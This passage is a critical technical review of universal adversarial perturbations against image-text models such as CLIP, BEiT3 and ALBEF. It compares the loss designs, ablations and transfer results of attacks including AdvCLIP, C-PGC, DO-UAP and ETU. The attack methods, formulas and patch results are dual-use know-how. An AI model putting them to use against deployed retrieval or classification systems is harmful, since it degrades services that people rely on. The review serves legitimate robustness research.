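The last layer of a classifier is usually linear. It has a weight vector wᵢ for each class, and the score of class i is wᵢ · z, where z is the feature vector that the earlier layers compute from the image. (Many classifiers also add a constant for each class.) Class y beats class l when (w_y − w_l) · z is positive, so the boundary between them is flat and perpendicular to w_y − w_l. The shortest step from z to that boundary is

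r = [ (w_y − w_l) · z / ‖w_y − w_l‖² ] × (w_l − w_y)

CLIP scales the image and caption embeddings to length 1 and scores the caption by their inner product. The formula is the same, with the caption embeddings as the weight vectors and the image embedding as z. Choosing the best caption is therefore linear classification with one class per caption.

For example, an image embedding of (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 with its matching text at (1, 0) and 0.6 with another text at (0, 1). The difference w_l − w_y is (−1, 1), its squared length is 2, and the gap between the scores is 0.2. The smallest step to the boundary is therefore (−0.1, 0.1), which moves the image to (0.7, 0.7), where both texts score 0.7. Any further step in the same direction gives the wrong text the higher score. CLIP would also rescale the new vector to length 1, but this multiplies both scores by the same positive number, which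 keeps their order.

Zheng's group built their attack on an already known link between texts and class weights. *Predicting Deep Zero-Shot Convolutional Neural Networks using Textual Descriptions* (2015) used a neural network to predict a class's weight vector from a description of the class. Radford and colleagues described CLIP's text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier, and *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still builds its zero-shot classifier this way.

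The attacker changes pixels, not embeddings, so the derivation must account for the image encoder. A boundary that is flat in embedding space is curved in pixel space. If J(x) is the encoder's Jacobian at image x, the pixel direction that closes the gap fastest is J(x)ᵀ(w_l − w_y), and this vector replaces w_l − w_y in the step. The rest of the method is DeepFool with captions as labels, including the repeated steps and the 2% overshoot. As in Algorithm 1, an outer loop goes through the images and adds the change computed for each one to a single shared perturbation.

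The derivation shows how to break one match. It doesn't explain why one perturbation should break thousands, because J(x) and the nearest captions differ from image to image. For one perturbation to work on many images, the pushes that break individual matches must have directions in common, as they did for CaffeNet. Zheng and colleagues don't measure whether this is true for image-text matching.

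### Crossing k boundaries at once

Crossing one boundary only drops the true caption from first place to second. The attacker has to cross at least ten boundaries to make retrieval fail at R@10.

A third text in the example, at (−0.6, 0.8), has a score of 0. After the step to (0.7, 0.7) it scores 0.14, so the matching text is still in the top two. To reach the boundary between the matching text and the third text, the image must move from its original point by (−0.4, 0.2), to (0.4, 0.8), where the three texts score 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. That step is about three times as long as the first.

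The group's inner loop starts with a list of k wrong captions. As they write it, each pass moves the image towards the boundary it is furthest from crossing, and the loop ends when all k captions score higher than the true one.

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, had already solved the same problem for classifiers differently. They sum the unit vectors pointing towards the k nearest boundaries and move in that direction. Their experiments suggest that designing a perturbation to cross k boundaries matters less for universal perturbations than for per-image ones. On handwritten digits, the per-image method DeepFool never pushed the original label out of the top two. But the ordinary universal perturbation for VGG-16, with an l-infinity budget of 10, pushed it out of the top three on 68.8% of ImageNet images, and the version designed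 for the top three did so on 73.2%. As in image-to-image retrieval, a fixed pattern evidently carries many images well past the first boundary. Zheng's group used k = 10 and didn't report results for k = 1, so how much the larger k helps on CLIP is unknown.

Finding the k nearest boundaries exactly would require a gradient for each of the 5,000 captions in the training set. The group instead picks the k wrong captions with the highest cosine similarity to the image. This is fast but approximate, since the distance to a boundary also depends on how far apart the true and wrong captions are. Suppose one wrong caption is almost a paraphrase of the true one, with a similarity of 0.98 between them, and its similarity to the image is 0.02 lower than the true caption's. Another wrong caption is at right angles to the true one, and its similarity to the image is 0.1 lower. In embedding space, the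 first boundary is 0.1 away and the second is 0.07 away, but the shortcut ranks the paraphrase first.

### The reverse direction

When the query is a caption, the attacker would have to change its words to move it across a boundary. Zheng and colleagues instead keep the caption fixed and perturb every image in the collection. The image embeddings act as the weight vectors in this case, so perturbing the images moves the boundaries and changes which image the model matches to the caption.

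This is a different problem, because the same perturbation affects both the correct image and the other images. Let the caption be (1, 0), its image (0.8, 0.6) and a second image (0.6, 0.8). If the perturbation turns both images 30 degrees away from the caption, their scores fall from 0.8 and 0.6 to about 0.39 and 0.12, so the correct image still ranks first. But if the first image is the query, a text at (0, 1) would now score higher than the correct caption, so the same perturbation does break caption retrieval.

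The group saw something similar on CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder. One of the two attacks cut R@1 from 82.2% to 1.6% in caption retrieval, but only from 62.1% to 25.9% in image retrieval. The other cut both below 0.1%. The paper's main text implies that the weaker attack moves images across caption boundaries, but an appendix swaps the descriptions of the two attacks. The main text is probably right, since its explanation matches the rotation example. If so, treating retrieval as classification over captions wasn't enough to break image retrieval on this encoder. On ViT-L/14, however, the weaker attack cut R@1 in image retrieval to 1.6%.

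### Patches and whole-image perturbations on CLIP

The group computed its perturbations from 1,000 Flickr30K training images and tested them on the Flickr30K test set. Most experiments use a patch, a 38-by-38-pixel square that replaces the bottom right corner of every image and covers 3% of the image. The whole-image perturbations use the same budgets as the founding experiment. The table gives R@1 for the stronger of the two attacks, so lower numbers mean more damage.

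| Encoder and task | No attack | Patch | Whole image, l-infinity 10 | Whole image, l2 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, caption retrieval | 82.2% | 0.0% | 38.8% | 36.0% |
| ViT-B/16, image retrieval | 62.1% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 8.4% |
| ViT-B/32, caption retrieval | 78.6% | 1.0% | 41.0% | 13.7% |
| ViT-B/32, image retrieval | 58.8% | 3.0% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| ViT-L/14, caption retrieval | 85.3% | 0.0% | 42.4% | 24.9% |
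| ViT-L/14, image retrieval | 64.8% | 0.1% | 8.2% | 14.1% |

The patch breaks almost everything, but the comparison uses unequal budgets. A patch pixel may take any value. The patch has 4,332 values, so an average change of 30 out of 255 would use up the l2 budget of 2,000, and a colourful patch probably changes its pixels by much more than that. The patch is also plainly visible. Zheng and colleagues give another reason for its success, that adding a whole-image pattern can push pixel values out of range, and clipping them then alters the pattern differently for each image. This may contribute, but being free to change pixels without limit seems enough to explain the result. Zheng and colleagues report no control with a random patch.

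*AdvCLIP* (2023) proposed an earlier universal patch for CLIP and also found patches more damaging than whole-image perturbations. In seven of eight comparisons, a patch method from 2017 lowered retrieval scores more than any of six whole-image methods. The original universal perturbation lowered them by at most 20 points.

The boundary method's whole-image results are weaker than those of simpler methods. With the l-infinity budget, it reduced R@1 for caption retrieval on ViT-B/16 from 82.2% to 38.8%, so it broke between 53% and 74% of the originally correct matches. UniA, which only pushes an image's embedding away from its starting point, broke 92% on the same type of encoder. UniA had a slightly larger budget (12 instead of 10) and used the test images in its search, but these advantages seem too small to explain the whole gap. The results were closer in image retrieval, where the boundary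 method broke at least 85% of matches and UniA broke 91%.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) were surprised to find in *X-Transfer Attacks* that an objective much like UniA's performed as well as methods designed specifically for CLIP. They don't list Zheng's method among their baselines, but there is still little sign that computing exact distances to caption boundaries makes a better whole-image perturbation. It is also slow, taking about 18 hours on one graphics card for fifty passes over 1,000 images.

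### Other collections, tasks and models

A patch computed with Flickr30K captions worked just as well on MSCOCO, where the boundaries are entirely different. The patch from the combined attack, which uses both directions, cut R@1 for caption retrieval on ViT-B/16 from 52.4% to 0.02%.

The same patches also broke CLIP's classification from label names. On ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 0.12% on ImageNet, from 66.6% to 1.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 90.1% to 10.7% on CIFAR-10. Guessing would give 0.1%, 1% and 10%, so on this encoder the patch reduced accuracy to about chance on all three. These results therefore give little support to Zheng and colleagues' argument that datasets with fewer classes are harder to attack because their boundaries are sparser. The experiment tried a perturbation built for retrieval on classification with the same encoder. A fair test of classifier methods would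 also try a perturbation built for classification on retrieval, which the group didn't do.

In another test, they froze the CLIP encoders and trained new layers on top. On NUS-WIDE, a collection of labelled images with text, the ViT-B/16 patch lowered R@1 from 66.9% to 11.5% in caption retrieval and from 61.8% to 16.8% in image retrieval. The ViT-L/14 patch lowered R@1 in image retrieval only from 61.2% to 48.6%.

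BEiT3, a larger image-text model, was vulnerable too. A patch computed on a version tuned for MSCOCO cut that version's R@1 in caption retrieval from 79.0% to 0.2%. The same patch cut the R@1 of a second version, tuned for Flickr30K, from 96.3% to 4.1%. A whole-image perturbation with an l2 budget of 2,000 lowered the second version's R@1 only to 56.6%. BEiT3 takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so that budget allows an average change of about 3 per pixel value, compared with 5 on CLIP.

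In all these tests, the target shares its encoder or its pre-training with the surrogate. The group acknowledges that attacking CLIP with new layers on top isn't strictly a transfer attack, and the same caution applies to two versions of BEiT3.

### The comparison with AdvCLIP

Zheng and colleagues reran AdvCLIP with the same 1,000 images, patch size and position as their own method. Across the three encoders, AdvCLIP's patches reduced R@1 to 2.3% to 10.8% in caption retrieval and 18.3% to 25.7% in image retrieval. The patches from their own method reduced it to at most 0.5% in caption retrieval and 3.7% in image retrieval.

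The original AdvCLIP results look much stronger than the rerun. The table shows how many points each patch took off retrieval scores on a ViT-B/16 encoder with new layers on top, first for caption retrieval and then for image retrieval. The first column gives the drop in mean average precision, which reflects the whole ranking, and the others give the drop in R@1.

| Collection | AdvCLIP, original results | AdvCLIP, rerun | Zheng and colleagues |
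|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 67 / 58 | 30 / 11 | 55 / 45 |
| Wikipedia | 55 / 62 | 47 / 24 | 55 / 44 |

The size of the training collection can't be the main reason here. The original patch came from NUS-WIDE images, and *AdvCLIP* reports that larger collections generally help, but on this encoder patches from smaller collections did almost as well. The different measures, the training of the new layers and the settings of the rerun could all contribute. ViT-B/16 was also the encoder on which AdvCLIP usually did best. Zheng's method clearly won the group's own comparison, but the size of its advantage over a well-tuned AdvCLIP is uncertain.

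### Where the analogy stops

Unlike a classifier, whose boundaries are fixed once training ends, a retrieval model gets new boundaries whenever someone adds a caption. The MSCOCO results suggest that this difference matters little in practice, because a patch that moves images far enough works regardless of exactly where the boundaries are.

The case of several correct captions is more complicated. In the first example, a second correct caption at (0.28, 0.96) would also start with a score of 0.8. The step (−0.1, 0.1) lowers the first correct caption's score to 0.7 but raises the second's to 0.87, so the image still matches a correct caption. The shortest step past one correct caption may therefore move the image towards another.

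The derivation doesn't hold for models that rank matches with fusion layers. ALBEF and TCL rank their shortlists by a matching score that isn't an inner product of two embeddings, so a caption no longer corresponds to a weight vector, and choosing rival captions by cosine similarity may give the wrong ones. The 2026 attack by Zhang and colleagues uses only the separate image and text encoders, partly because some models have no fusion layers. DeepFool needs only scores with gradients, so an attacker could still apply it to the matching score, but they would have to run each rival caption through the fusion layers separately.

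## Ablation experiments on perturbations made for image-text models

Besides MUAP, universal attacks built specifically for image-text models include AdvCLIP, ETU, C-PGC, DO-UAP and ARG-Attack. These attacks change the loss, the training images or the network that produces the perturbation, and usually more than one of these. Ablation experiments, which repeat an attack with one part removed, help identify which parts matter. They also provide evidence for or against the claim that classifier methods fall short because they ignore the text. If the claim is right, removing the part that uses the captions should weaken the attack most.

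### The modality gap

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient and Effective Universal Adversarial Attack against Vision-Language Pre-training Models* that attacking an image-text model takes more than the most obvious loss, which lowers the similarity between a perturbed image and its caption. Their reason is the modality gap, the separation between the regions that image and text embeddings occupy. On Flickr30K, they measured an average cosine similarity of 0.456 between CLIP's embeddings of images and of their own captions, an angle of about 63 degrees, so even matching pairs are far apart.

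A small example shows how the gap can waste an attacker's effort. Suppose each embedding has two values, the first for the kind of input (positive for images, negative for texts) and the second for the content (positive for dogs, negative for cats). A dog photograph is at (1, 1), the caption "dog" at (−1, 1) and the caption "cat" at (−1, −1). The table gives cosine similarities for the photograph before the attack and after two possible moves.

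| Photograph at | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to clean photograph | Best caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), clean | 0 | −1 | 1 | dog |
| (3, 1) | −0.45 | −0.89 | 0.89 | dog |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | cat |

Moving the photograph to (3, 1) only takes it further from all texts. Its similarity to the true caption falls by 0.45, which is progress under an image-text loss, but "dog" is still the best caption. Moving it to (1, −1) changes the content and breaks the match. The similarity between the perturbed and clean photographs separates the two moves more clearly, because it falls by only 0.11 in the first case and by 1 in the second.

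Yang and colleagues make a slightly different argument, which they illustrate with a diagram instead of measurements. A perturbed image can move away from the caption used in the search but stay close to other images with the same content. It may then still match other captions of the same photograph. Their method, DO-UAP, therefore maximises

L = L_t + αL_u

where L_t is the image-text loss and L_u measures how far the perturbed image has moved from the clean image, and the altered caption from the original caption. They optimise the pixels directly and also replace one word of each caption. To test L_u, they varied its weight α on CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder. The table gives white-box success rates on Flickr30K.

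| α | Caption retrieval | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (image-text loss alone) | 87.7% | 91.9% |
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| 1 | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| 10 | 91.6% | 92.3% |

The group concludes that the image-text loss alone is insufficient, but that loss alone broke 88% to 92% of the matches. Adding L_u raised this share by four points in caption retrieval and two in image retrieval. These gains are probably larger than chance would produce with about 1,000 test images, but modest.

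The experiment has no run without the image-text loss. But at α = 10, that loss had only a tenth of the weight of L_u, and the attack harmed caption retrieval almost as much as at α = 1. UniA, which uses no captions, broke 91.9% of matches on the same kind of encoder, although using the test images in its search gave it an advantage. The image-text loss may therefore be no more necessary than L_u in a white-box attack on CLIP. The ablation doesn't test transfer, where captions could matter more.

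### Reversing contrastive training

Fang and colleagues use captions in another way in C-PGC. Contrastive training treats an image's own captions as positives, which it pulls towards the image, and other captions as negatives, which it pushes away. C-PGC swaps the roles. The true captions become the negatives, and the positives are captions unlike the image. To find them, the group draws a batch of caption sets at random and takes the set farthest from the clean image. For each true caption t, let s(t) = exp( cos( f_I(x + v), f_T(t) ) / τ ), and let T be the sum of s over the true captions and F the sum over the far ones. The loss to minimise is

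log [ T / (T + F) ]

with a temperature τ of 0.1. Suppose there is one true caption with a similarity of 0.5 and one far caption with a similarity of 0.1. T is then 148, F is 2.7 and the loss is −0.02. If the perturbation brings both similarities to 0.2, the loss falls to −0.69. If it lowers the true caption to 0.1 and raises the far one to 0.3, the loss falls to −2.13.

An exact reversal of the training loss would be −log [ F / (T + F) ], which differs from C-PGC's formula as printed. The difference affects which images the search concentrates on. In C-PGC's formula, the gradient with respect to the gap between the two similarities is proportional to F / (T + F). In the example, it rises from 2% of its maximum at the start to 88% once the far caption is the better match. The loss therefore gives most weight to images whose match is already broken, the same weakness that uncapped cross-entropy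 has on classifiers. The exact reversal would give most weight to intact matches. Fang and colleagues don't compare the two losses.

*AdvCLIP* had already used a loss of the same form, but with the other captions in the batch instead of the far ones. C-PGC is new mainly in its choice of captions.

C-PGC adds an image-distance loss, the negative Euclidean distance between the embeddings of the perturbed and clean images. C-PGC computes this loss over copies of each image at five sizes, with random noise added, and gives it a weight of 0.1.

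The perturbation comes from a generator that starts from a fixed block of random numbers. Cross-attention layers in the generator also take in the average embedding of the training image's captions. They calculate

softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) · V

where the queries Q come from the generator's intermediate features, the keys K and values V come from the caption embeddings, and d is the length of a query. The layer's output is a mix of caption information, weighted by how well each key fits the query.

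Using captions as input is odd for a universal attack, because the generator's output can then change from one training image to the next. According to the published pseudocode, the attacker keeps the pattern from the last training step, so the attack uses a single fixed pattern that still depends on the captions of whichever image came last.

### Which part of C-PGC matters

Using ALBEF as the surrogate, the group removed or replaced each part of the method. The table gives success rates for caption retrieval on Flickr30K. The last column gives the average rate across the five models not used in the search (TCL, X-VLM, BLIP and two versions of CLIP).

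| Version of C-PGC | ALBEF (white-box) | TCL | Average of five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.1% | 62.1% | 45.0% |
| No contrastive loss | 76.5% | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| Cosine distance to true captions instead | 65.2% | 36.1% | 37.0% |
| Squared distance to true captions instead | 81.1% | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Random captions as positives | 61.9% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| No image-distance loss | 79.5% | 56.5% | 42.2% |
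| No cross-attention | 85.2% | 45.8% | 36.0% |

The contrastive loss contributes most to transfer. Removing it lowers the average rate by 12 points and the rate on TCL by 27. In the two runs with a plain distance loss, pushing the image away from its true captions recovers 4 or 5 of the 12 points. The other 7 or 8 come from contrasting true captions with far ones.

Perturbations trained with random positives transferred about as well as those trained with the plain distance losses, so the choice of far captions accounts for most of the contrastive loss's advantage in transfer. On ALBEF itself, random positives gave 61.9%, which is worse than leaving out the contrastive loss. This may be because random captions pull the shared perturbation in a new direction at every step, while the farthest captions are often similar from image to image. Counting how often the search picks the same far captions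 would test this.

Removing the image-distance loss weakened the attack by 11 points on ALBEF but by only 3 in transfer. In DO-UAP's ablation, a loss within each modality also helped on the surrogate, though by less. The two experiments suggest that the image loss mainly strengthens the white-box attack, while a well-chosen caption loss mainly improves transfer. MulA doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since its caption term clearly helped transfer from only one of four surrogates. But MulA pushes images away from their own captions without pulling them towards others, and that kind of loss also gave only a small gain in C-PGC.

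Cross-attention raised the success rate by 9 points in transfer and 5 on ALBEF. Fang and colleagues attribute this gain to the information in the captions, but the layers also make the generator larger and vary its output during training, which could also help. Feeding random vectors into the same layers would separate the effect of the captions from the other two. In image retrieval on the ResNet version of CLIP, the success rate is 40.6% without cross-attention and at least 65% for every other version in the main ablation. The 40.6% looks like a misprint, and it inflates the average loss of 9.8 points that they report for removing these layers.

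C-PGC trains a second generator for the text with mirrored versions of the same losses, so removing a loss apparently weakens both the image pattern and the replacement word. None of these runs can separate the two effects.

### The replaced word

In C-PGC, the text generator outputs an embedding, which the attacker maps to a word in the vocabulary. The same word goes into every caption, but its position varies. The attacker masks each word of a caption in turn and replaces the one whose masking changes the caption's embedding most.

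The substituted word can be harmless or make the caption absurd. In two examples from C-PGC, "luckily" replaces "safely" and "currently", and a person would still match the captions to the right photographs. DO-UAP substitutes "biennial", so one man wears a "biennial hat" and another "biennial a flute". Fang and colleagues measured the change with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two sentences. With ALBEF as the surrogate, C-PGC's altered captions scored 0.875, and those from two per-image attacks scored 0.852 and 0.846. The universal word therefore changes the meaning slightly less, probably because it was not optimised for the particular sentence.

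C-PGC is hard to compare with ETU because it also replaces a word, while ETU changes only the image. Fang and colleagues report no retrieval run, in the main results or appendices, where C-PGC changes only the image. One of their unsuccessful variants gives a rough idea of the word's effect. Its loss is only the squared distance between matching images and captions, without the image-distance loss. Each table cell gives the success rate for caption retrieval and then for image retrieval, with ALBEF as the surrogate.

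| Target | ETU | C-PGC, squared distance only | C-PGC, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF (white-box) | 78.0% / 84.6% | 12.0% / 30.8% | 90.1% / 88.8% |
| TCL | 29.9% / 35.9% | 14.4% / 35.1% | 62.1% / 64.5% |
| X-VLM | 14.3% / 22.0% | 11.4% / 30.8% | 20.5% / 39.4% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 23.8% / 39.2% | 37.3% / 56.1% | 43.1% / 65.9% |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 33.6% / 47.7% | 40.2% / 56.4% | 54.4% / 72.5% |
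| BLIP | 22.6% / 32.3% | 19.7% / 37.3% | 44.8% / 56.4% |

The unsuccessful variant broke only 12% of ALBEF's matches in caption retrieval, so its image pattern must be weak there. It still did better on both CLIP models than ETU, whose image pattern is strong on ALBEF, most likely because the variant also replaces a word in the text. On the ViT version of CLIP, the complete C-PGC is only 6 points ahead of this variant in caption retrieval and 10 in image retrieval, so much of its lead over ETU on that model probably comes from changing the text.

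The word accounts for much less of the effect on TCL, where the variant reached 14.4% in caption retrieval, against 62.1% for the complete method. Comparing the two methods gives only a rough estimate of the word's contribution, because the variant's word may be weaker than the one the complete method finds, and the variant's image pattern may have some effect on other models.

Other results suggest that the word matters. Fang and colleagues found that allowing more words to be replaced affected transfer more than white-box success. Zhang and Huang's later attack broke most of ALBEF's image-retrieval matches using only the replaced word. C-PGC also appears to separate images from captions more than ETU does when transferred from ALBEF to the ViT version of CLIP (3.4 compared with 0.4, apparently in percent). But that measurement uses the altered captions, so it has the same problem.

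C-PGC's image pattern does transfer between models to some extent. A pattern made using ALBEF lowered BLIP's CIDEr score on captioning from 133.3 to 92.5. BLIP takes no caption as input in this task, so only the image was perturbed.

Some of the newest methods emphasize the text more. *MADA-Attack* (2026) attributes the weakness of existing universal perturbations to their focus on images, although C-PGC and DO-UAP already change both images and captions. Fang's group acknowledges that C-PGC ignores how the image pattern and the word interact. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, add a term that aligns the gradient directions of the image and text perturbations. Because these attacks use the text more, image-only runs become more important for judging the image pattern.

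### Moving images together or changing their neighbours

As with the boundary method, a perturbation that moves all image embeddings in the same way can break caption retrieval while leaving image retrieval mostly intact. If the perturbation adds the same vector s to every image embedding, each image's score with text embedding t changes by s · t. That amount differs between captions but is the same for every image, so it can't change how the images rank for a given caption. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 complicates this, but the tendency remains. An attack on image retrieval therefore has to change the positions of the image embeddings relative to one another.

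AdvCLIP, the earliest of these five methods, includes a loss for this purpose. It builds a graph that gives the probability of image i being a neighbour of image j:

p(i | j) = [ 2 − (d(i, j) − ρ(j)) ] / Σₖ [ 2 − (d(j, k) − ρ(j)) ]

Here d is the cosine distance between two embeddings and ρ(j) is the distance from j to its nearest neighbour. With three neighbours at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the bracketed terms are 2, 1.7 and 1.2, and the probabilities are 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24. The generator is trained to maximise the cross-entropy between the graphs for clean and perturbed images, and its training also compares the perturbed images' graph with one for the captions. Because the probabilities are so even, the loss responds weakly to large changes in the order of the neighbours. If the patch swapped the nearest and farthest of the three, the cross-entropy would rise only from 1.08 to 1.16.

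The rest of AdvCLIP's objective pushes each perturbed image away from its clean version and its caption, limits the size of the change, and tries to fool a discriminator, a second network that learns to recognise perturbed images. AdvCLIP tests the neighbourhood loss on a ResNet-50 CLIP model with NUS-WIDE images, and reports that the combination worked well and that pushing images away from their original position was not enough by itself.

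The evidence for this is hard to check. The group gives the results only as charts, and it defines the run labelled "Adv_only" as the one without the adversarial loss, which contradicts both the label and the group's conclusion. When the group computed and tested patches on NUS-WIDE, the full method also affected image retrieval less than caption retrieval. Averaged over five encoders, mean average precision fell by 48 points in caption retrieval and by 18 in image retrieval, as one would expect if the patch still moved many images together. The difference was smaller on some other collections.

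The ablation never removes the generator, the discriminator or the patch. A comparison with an ordinary patch method from 2017 helps a little. Over eight tests on two encoders, the ordinary patch lowered retrieval scores by an average of 18 points and AdvCLIP lowered them by 58. If the group tuned both methods equally well, the new losses and the generator together must explain most of that difference. Zheng's rerun found AdvCLIP much weaker, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

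Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models*, also target the relations between embeddings. Their method, ARG-Attack, optimises the perturbation directly with three losses:

- A cosine loss turns the image embeddings away from their original direction.
- A centre-shift loss draws perturbed embeddings towards a shared centre.
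- A relational polarity loss disrupts the matching between images and texts.

Drawing the images towards one point could damage image retrieval in a way that a common shift can't. If all perturbed images ended up at nearly the same point, they would all get nearly the same score for any given caption, and small accidental differences would decide the ranking.

Ye and colleagues attribute weak transfer to two features of earlier methods. Some methods, such as C-PGC, treat images and texts symmetrically, although the two have different roles. Others, such as UniA, MulA and ETU, use losses designed for probability distributions. They measure the difference between embeddings with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which requires first turning each embedding into probabilities, as if its coordinates were class scores. A cosine loss instead uses the embedding's direction, as CLIP does when it ranks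 captions.

The group reports that ARG-Attack transfers significantly better than earlier methods and is competitive in white-box tests. This doesn't confirm that asymmetry improves transfer, because the method also has new losses and an update rule inspired by Adam. A direct test would apply the same three losses symmetrically and leave everything else unchanged. Asymmetry could plausibly help, since an image pattern makes many tiny changes and a text attack makes one large change. C-PGC's ablations don't show whether it does, because they change the image and text sides at once.

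### Cropped perturbations and mixed images

ETU starts from MulA's objective, which pushes a perturbed image away from its clean version and its caption. Zhang, Huang and Bai add two parts to improve transfer. The first cuts a random region out of the perturbation, enlarges it to the full image size and optimises it with the same losses. Each region then has to work by itself, which should also reduce the pattern's dependence on interactions between distant regions.

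The second part, ScMix, makes the training images more varied. It takes two random crops of a photograph, enlarges them and blends them, then mixes in a little of another photograph:

1. Blend the crops with weights η and 1 − η, where η is at least 0.5.
2. Add 80% of the result to 20% of the other photograph.

If a pixel value is 100 in the first crop, 200 in the second and 50 in the other photograph, and η is 0.7, the blend is 130 and the final value is 114. Most of the original photograph's content remains, so its caption should still roughly fit. The attacker then pushes the perturbed mixture away from the blended embeddings of the two crops, the clean photograph and the caption.

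The group ran the attack with neither part, with each part alone and with both. The run with ScMix alone uses the mixed images to optimise the whole perturbation, while the complete method uses them to optimise its enlarged crops. The table gives average transfer rates for caption retrieval on Flickr30K. The ResNet-50 row leaves out TCL, whose figures repeat those for another surrogate. The labels in the TCL row are inconsistent, so that row follows the order used for the other surrogates.

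| Surrogate | Neither (MulA) | Crops only | ScMix only | Both (ETU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 23.9% | 24.6% | 25.0% | 30.7% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 11.5% | 12.6% | 13.7% | 15.6% |
| ALBEF | 14.8% | 17.8% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| TCL | 13.6% | 17.0% | 14.2% | 18.5% |

With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, ScMix and the crops each added about 1 point alone, and together they added 7. When the same perturbations were tested on MSCOCO, each part alone added about 2 points and the two together added 7. Removing only one part would therefore have made that part look responsible for most of the gain. With ALBEF and TCL as surrogates, the crops clearly matter more, and ScMix alone lowered transfer from ALBEF.

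Zhang, Huang and Bai think that varied images make the whole perturbation overfit the surrogate, while enlarged crops avoid this. Their main evidence is that ScMix alone transferred less well than crops alone from ViT-B/16 to ALBEF. But one run used only ScMix and the other only crops, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of ScMix. Compared with MulA, ScMix alone lowered the success rate on ALBEF only slightly, from 8.9% to 8.8% on Flickr30K and from 25.9% to 24.7% on MSCOCO. It did raise white-box success, particularly at R@10, where the rate for caption retrieval went from 76.6% to 83.8%, which is consistent with overfitting.

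The gains of the complete method, ETU, also depend on the target model. With perturbations made on ViT-B/16, ETU beat MulA by 14 points on the ResNet-50 CLIP and 17 on the ResNet-101 CLIP, by 4 or 5 on ALBEF and TCL, and by less than 1 on the other two vision transformers. ETU needs more computation per step because it uses three sets of losses, while MulA uses one. MulA was never run with as much computation, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation.

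Another experiment kept the crops but replaced ScMix with simpler ways of varying the images. When perturbations made on ViT-B/16 were tested on the ResNet-50 CLIP with MSCOCO, crops alone gave 71.3% in caption retrieval. Blending crops of the same photograph gave 73.9%, mixing in other photographs gave 75.6%, and ScMix, which does both, gave 78.6%. Changing only the scale of the images lowered the result to 68.4%, so adding variety doesn't always help.

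Yang and colleagues tested five image changes for use in DO-UAP and chose brightening. They expected a change to help if it made images more similar to their captions, because a perturbation can't break a match that doesn't already exist. Slight brightening was the only change that raised both average similarity, from 0.456 to 0.461, and white-box success, from 92.8% to 94.4%; the other four raised neither. Among those four, similarity was a less reliable guide to success. Cropping lowered similarity the most, to 0.448, but hurt the attack less than compression or noise, which left similarity almost unchanged. Across the six conditions, including no change, the correlation between similarity and success is about 0.55, which is weak evidence from so few points. The group also chose the brightness range using results on the test images, so the gain of under two points may be slightly optimistic.

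ETU's two additions improved transfer from all four surrogates, and neither depends much on text. Like ETU, PSP-UAP enlarges crops that contain its perturbation. It uses no captions or photographs, and it transferred unusually well between image classifiers. Part of the progress on image-text models therefore comes from techniques that also work on classifiers.

### Whether the attack needs a generator

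Fang and colleagues chose a generator because GAP did better than the original universal algorithm on image-text models. But those two methods differ in how they optimise the pattern as well as in its source. DO-UAP is a more useful comparison because it optimises the pixels directly but, like C-PGC, changes both the image and one word. Yang and colleagues averaged white-box results on Flickr30K over six models.

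| Method | Passes over the training data | Caption retrieval | Image retrieval | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | not stated | 73.8% | 80.5% | 5.2 |
| C-PGC | 2 | 83.7% | 85.7% | 6.7 |
| C-PGC | 40 | 88.5% | 90.5% | 134.2 |
| DO-UAP | 2 | 93.5% | 93.4% | 5.8 |

Direct optimisation did better than C-PGC even when the generator had twenty times as many passes. On MSCOCO, DO-UAP was within a point of the longer C-PGC run. A generator is therefore unnecessary for a strong white-box attack on these models. But the two methods use different losses and image changes, so the comparison doesn't show that the generator itself makes C-PGC weaker.

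DO-UAP's 23-fold speedup comes almost entirely from making fewer passes. With two passes each, DO-UAP took 5.8 hours and C-PGC took 6.7. Yang and colleagues don't repeat the retrieval comparison on models that weren't used to find the perturbation, and they leave improving transfer to future work. C-PGC's generator might still have an advantage in transfer, particularly since removing its cross-attention layers hurt transfer more than white-box success.

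## Transfer tests: unseen models, datasets and tasks

An attacker who publishes a perturbed image usually can't know which model will process it, or for what task. The original definition of universality covers only new images from the same distribution. Later experiments also changed the dataset, the task or the type of model, often several at once.

### Swapping the image collection

Fang and colleagues computed C-PGC perturbations on Flickr30K and tested them on MSCOCO, then did the reverse. The table compares these results with those from runs that used the same dataset for both steps. White-box rates are averages over six models, and transfer rates are averages over the thirty pairs of different models. Each cell gives the success rate for caption retrieval, then for image retrieval.

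| Tested on | Computed on | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | MSCOCO | 96.2% / 94.7% | 57.3% / 64.3% |
| MSCOCO | Flickr30K | 94.6% / 93.3% | 58.5% / 64.5% |
| Flickr30K | Flickr30K | 89.3% / 90.2% | 35.8% / 53.4% |
| Flickr30K | MSCOCO | 84.5% / 85.1% | 35.3% / 53.1% |

White-box rates fall by one to five points, but the average transfer rates hardly change, so the group's conclusion that the gap between the datasets weakens the attack holds only for the white-box rates. Individual results vary more. For example, on Flickr30K, X-VLM's white-box rate in caption retrieval falls from 93.3% to 80.0% when the perturbation comes from MSCOCO.

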